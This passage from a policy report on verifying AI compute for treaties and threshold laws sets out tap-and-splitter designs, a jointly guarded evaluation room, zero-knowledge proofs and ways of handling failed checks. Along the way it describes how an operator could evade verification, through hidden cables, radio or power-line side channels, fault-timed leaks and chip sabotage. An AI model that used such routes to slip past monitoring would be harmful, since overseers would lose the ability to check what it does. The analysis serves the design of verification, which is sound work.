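The objection is more serious for some operators than for others. A company that would face prosecution for tampering may not risk opening its servers to falsify a compute figure, so even imperfect signatures make its records more credible. A state with specialist laboratories might take that risk if it expected the tampering to go undetected.

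Developers may distrust the mechanism as well. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a back door that let the government listen in. Privacy and security concerns kept it from wide use. Petrie and colleagues want their whole design to be open source, partly so that every party can check it for back doors.

### Cankaya's design for rival states

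Cankaya starts from the hardest case, in which the operator is a state working with all its companies, and the verifier is another state that would steal the operator's models if it could. His working draft describes a system that either side could check without trusting the other's electronics:

1. A network tap on the cluster's link hashes the data that pass, without interpreting them.
2. The hashes leave on a fibre that a splitter divides between the operator and the verifier, and each side notes when they arrive. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
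3. The operator stores the original data with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier chooses hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated evaluation room in the operator's data centre.
5. The operator enters the matching data. Computers in the room confirm the hashes, repeat the declared work and test it against the agreed rules.
6. If the computers agree, the result goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, this can be as little as the hashes that the verifier chose.

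The original data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The verifier can also repeat old checks with better software, so an operator that cheats risks being caught later by methods that don't exist yet.

The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They have different hardware and software but receive the same inputs, and their outputs must match before anything leaves the room. If the verifier's cluster added a piece of the model to its output, the mismatch would block the release. The operator's cluster also couldn't approve a false record by itself.

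Repeating a training step quickly takes AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya therefore proposes using a very simple computer to send the chips only the inputs. This computer would withhold the operator's claimed result so that a corrupted chip couldn't simply copy it. Once the chips finished, it would compare their result with the claimed one.

The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed to fingerprint outside traffic works on the same principle. When it needs a random number, each side's equipment first commits to a secret number. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the outcome. Splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends.

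Cankaya thinks it is close to impossible for the two states to build a trusted chip together. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon during manufacture, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A basic fibre splitter, by contrast, is two strands of glass fused together, with no logic that could hide a malicious function. Either side can examine it under a microscope or send it to a laboratory.

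The design still depends on the clusters not sharing a weakness, because an attacker who knew of a flaw in software common to all three could defeat them together. The clusters must also produce identical results from honest work, which requires the exact repeatability described earlier.

### Proofs instead of a shared room

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the evaluation room. Such a proof lets the operator show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. The verifier's equipment would then never have to handle the model.

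Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. This may already be fast enough to check a sample of inference requests. He calculates that if a fleet of 200,000 GPUs served a model of that size, 100 of them could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

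Proving training is much further from being practical. At the same speed, proving only the forward pass of one 16-million-token training step would take a single A100 about 73 days, even for this small model. The proofs also use whole numbers, and nobody has yet shown an efficient way to reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips in them.

### Why the buildings need guards

A tap captures only the data that pass through it. The operator could run a hidden cable around it, or send data out by radio or along a power line. Cankaya therefore proposes that both sides continuously monitor who enters, which machines they touch, the perimeter, the cables to the taps, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. The verifier's sensors would send out only an alarm. Inspectors would check random samples of the splitters, one-way links and seals.

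He doesn't think the guards need to block every bit. If hidden channels carried no more than one kilobit per second, the operator would need about 250 years to get a 1 TB model out. But a 1,000-character answer would take only eight seconds, so a secretly run model could still send out short, valuable results.

The evaluation room needs much stricter protection, because the verifier's own programmable computers handle the developer's weights and data there. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. But the room might need only three racks, so guarding it this closely is more practical than doing the same for a whole data centre. The operator can also insist that teams of inspectors have mixed backgrounds and watch each other.

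When the owner is the suspect, both chip signatures and Cankaya's instruments require outsiders to guard the building, which is expensive and politically difficult. But Cankaya's instruments can be added to existing clusters and don't depend on a key inside a chip staying secret. He wants installation to take weeks or months rather than years.

The draft leaves several practical questions open, including how to install the equipment securely, how to power it and where to put the verifier's end of the link. It also traces a user's request through the system rather than a training step, and taps on the outside links can't capture a training step.

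### When a check fails

A check can fail because a stray cosmic ray flipped a bit, the checking software misjudged an unusual case, or the operator cheated, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Using Meta's figures for Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Treating every anomaly as a violation would therefore soon destroy the agreement, but the verifier can't accept every excuse either, because the operator could then blame its cheating on faults.

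Excuses also weaken deterrence. Cankaya assumes that an operator that wants to stay hidden won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the operator can pass off half of all detected violations as faults, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

His design distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but repeating the work gives a different result, the cause may be false settings, a technical fault or undeclared work. If the clusters in the evaluation room disagree with each other, no result leaves the room and both sides investigate.

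Either side can misuse apparent faults. An operator could leak hidden information by choosing exactly when a response breaks off, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about one kilobit a day at normal failure rates. The verifier could set up its equipment to report a false disagreement, signaling one bit about the secret data. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

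Cankaya doesn't specify how to investigate a failed check, partly because that is a political question, but says disclosure should increase in stages until both sides can attribute the failure to error or malice. They might first repeat the check on different equipment, to rule out a fault in the evaluation room. The operator could then supply repair logs and exact software versions, and the verifier could check neighbouring records from the same servers. Inspectors would examine the servers only if these steps didn't settle the matter. Each stage would need a deadline, or the operator could delay until the evidence was gone.

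A trial period would show how often honest work fails a check. Suppose one check in 10,000 fails during the trial, and the verifier later runs 3,000 checks in a month. If failures are independent, the chance of five or more failures that month is about one in 60,000. But one software bug could cause all five, so investigators should look for a common cause before accusing anyone.

Chip enclosures have the same problem, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could disrupt training on thousands of chips. If each enclosure gave one false alarm a century, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly three a day. If every alarm permanently disabled a chip, the operator would lose 1% of the cluster each year. For an audit of past use, it would be better to record the alarm and send an inspector.

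### How much detail a threshold audit needs

Cankaya wants evidence that can identify every forward pass because he expects total training compute to be too coarse a measure for many rules. These rules would require models to reason in a form people can read, require developers to report models during and after training, allow only approved models to run, and ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. Two models trained with 10^26 FLOP each could differ on all of these points, so he is right about a treaty with such rules.

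Under a domestic threshold law, however, the auditor has to establish the run's total compute, and a rough upper limit is often enough. For example, the full-peak calculation shows that any run of fewer than 14 million H100-hours stayed below the American threshold, even with 8-bit arithmetic. Once the auditor has confirmed the hours and ruled out other chips, nobody needs to see the weights or training data.

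For a larger run, the auditor must determine how efficiently the chips worked and which model they trained. This requires detailed evidence, such as a timed demonstration or a rerun of a few training steps, but only from selected parts of one run. The developer could let the auditor collect this evidence on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. A permanent record of all traffic and a jointly guarded evaluation room would be excessive for this purpose.

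A domestic auditor should therefore begin with the least revealing records and ask for more only if the total remains in doubt. Chip signatures can make those records harder to falsify, but even a perfect FLOP meter wouldn't be enough in every case. For example, the EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used for safety tests. The chips do similar arithmetic for both, so the auditor still has to learn enough about each large job to decide whether it counts.
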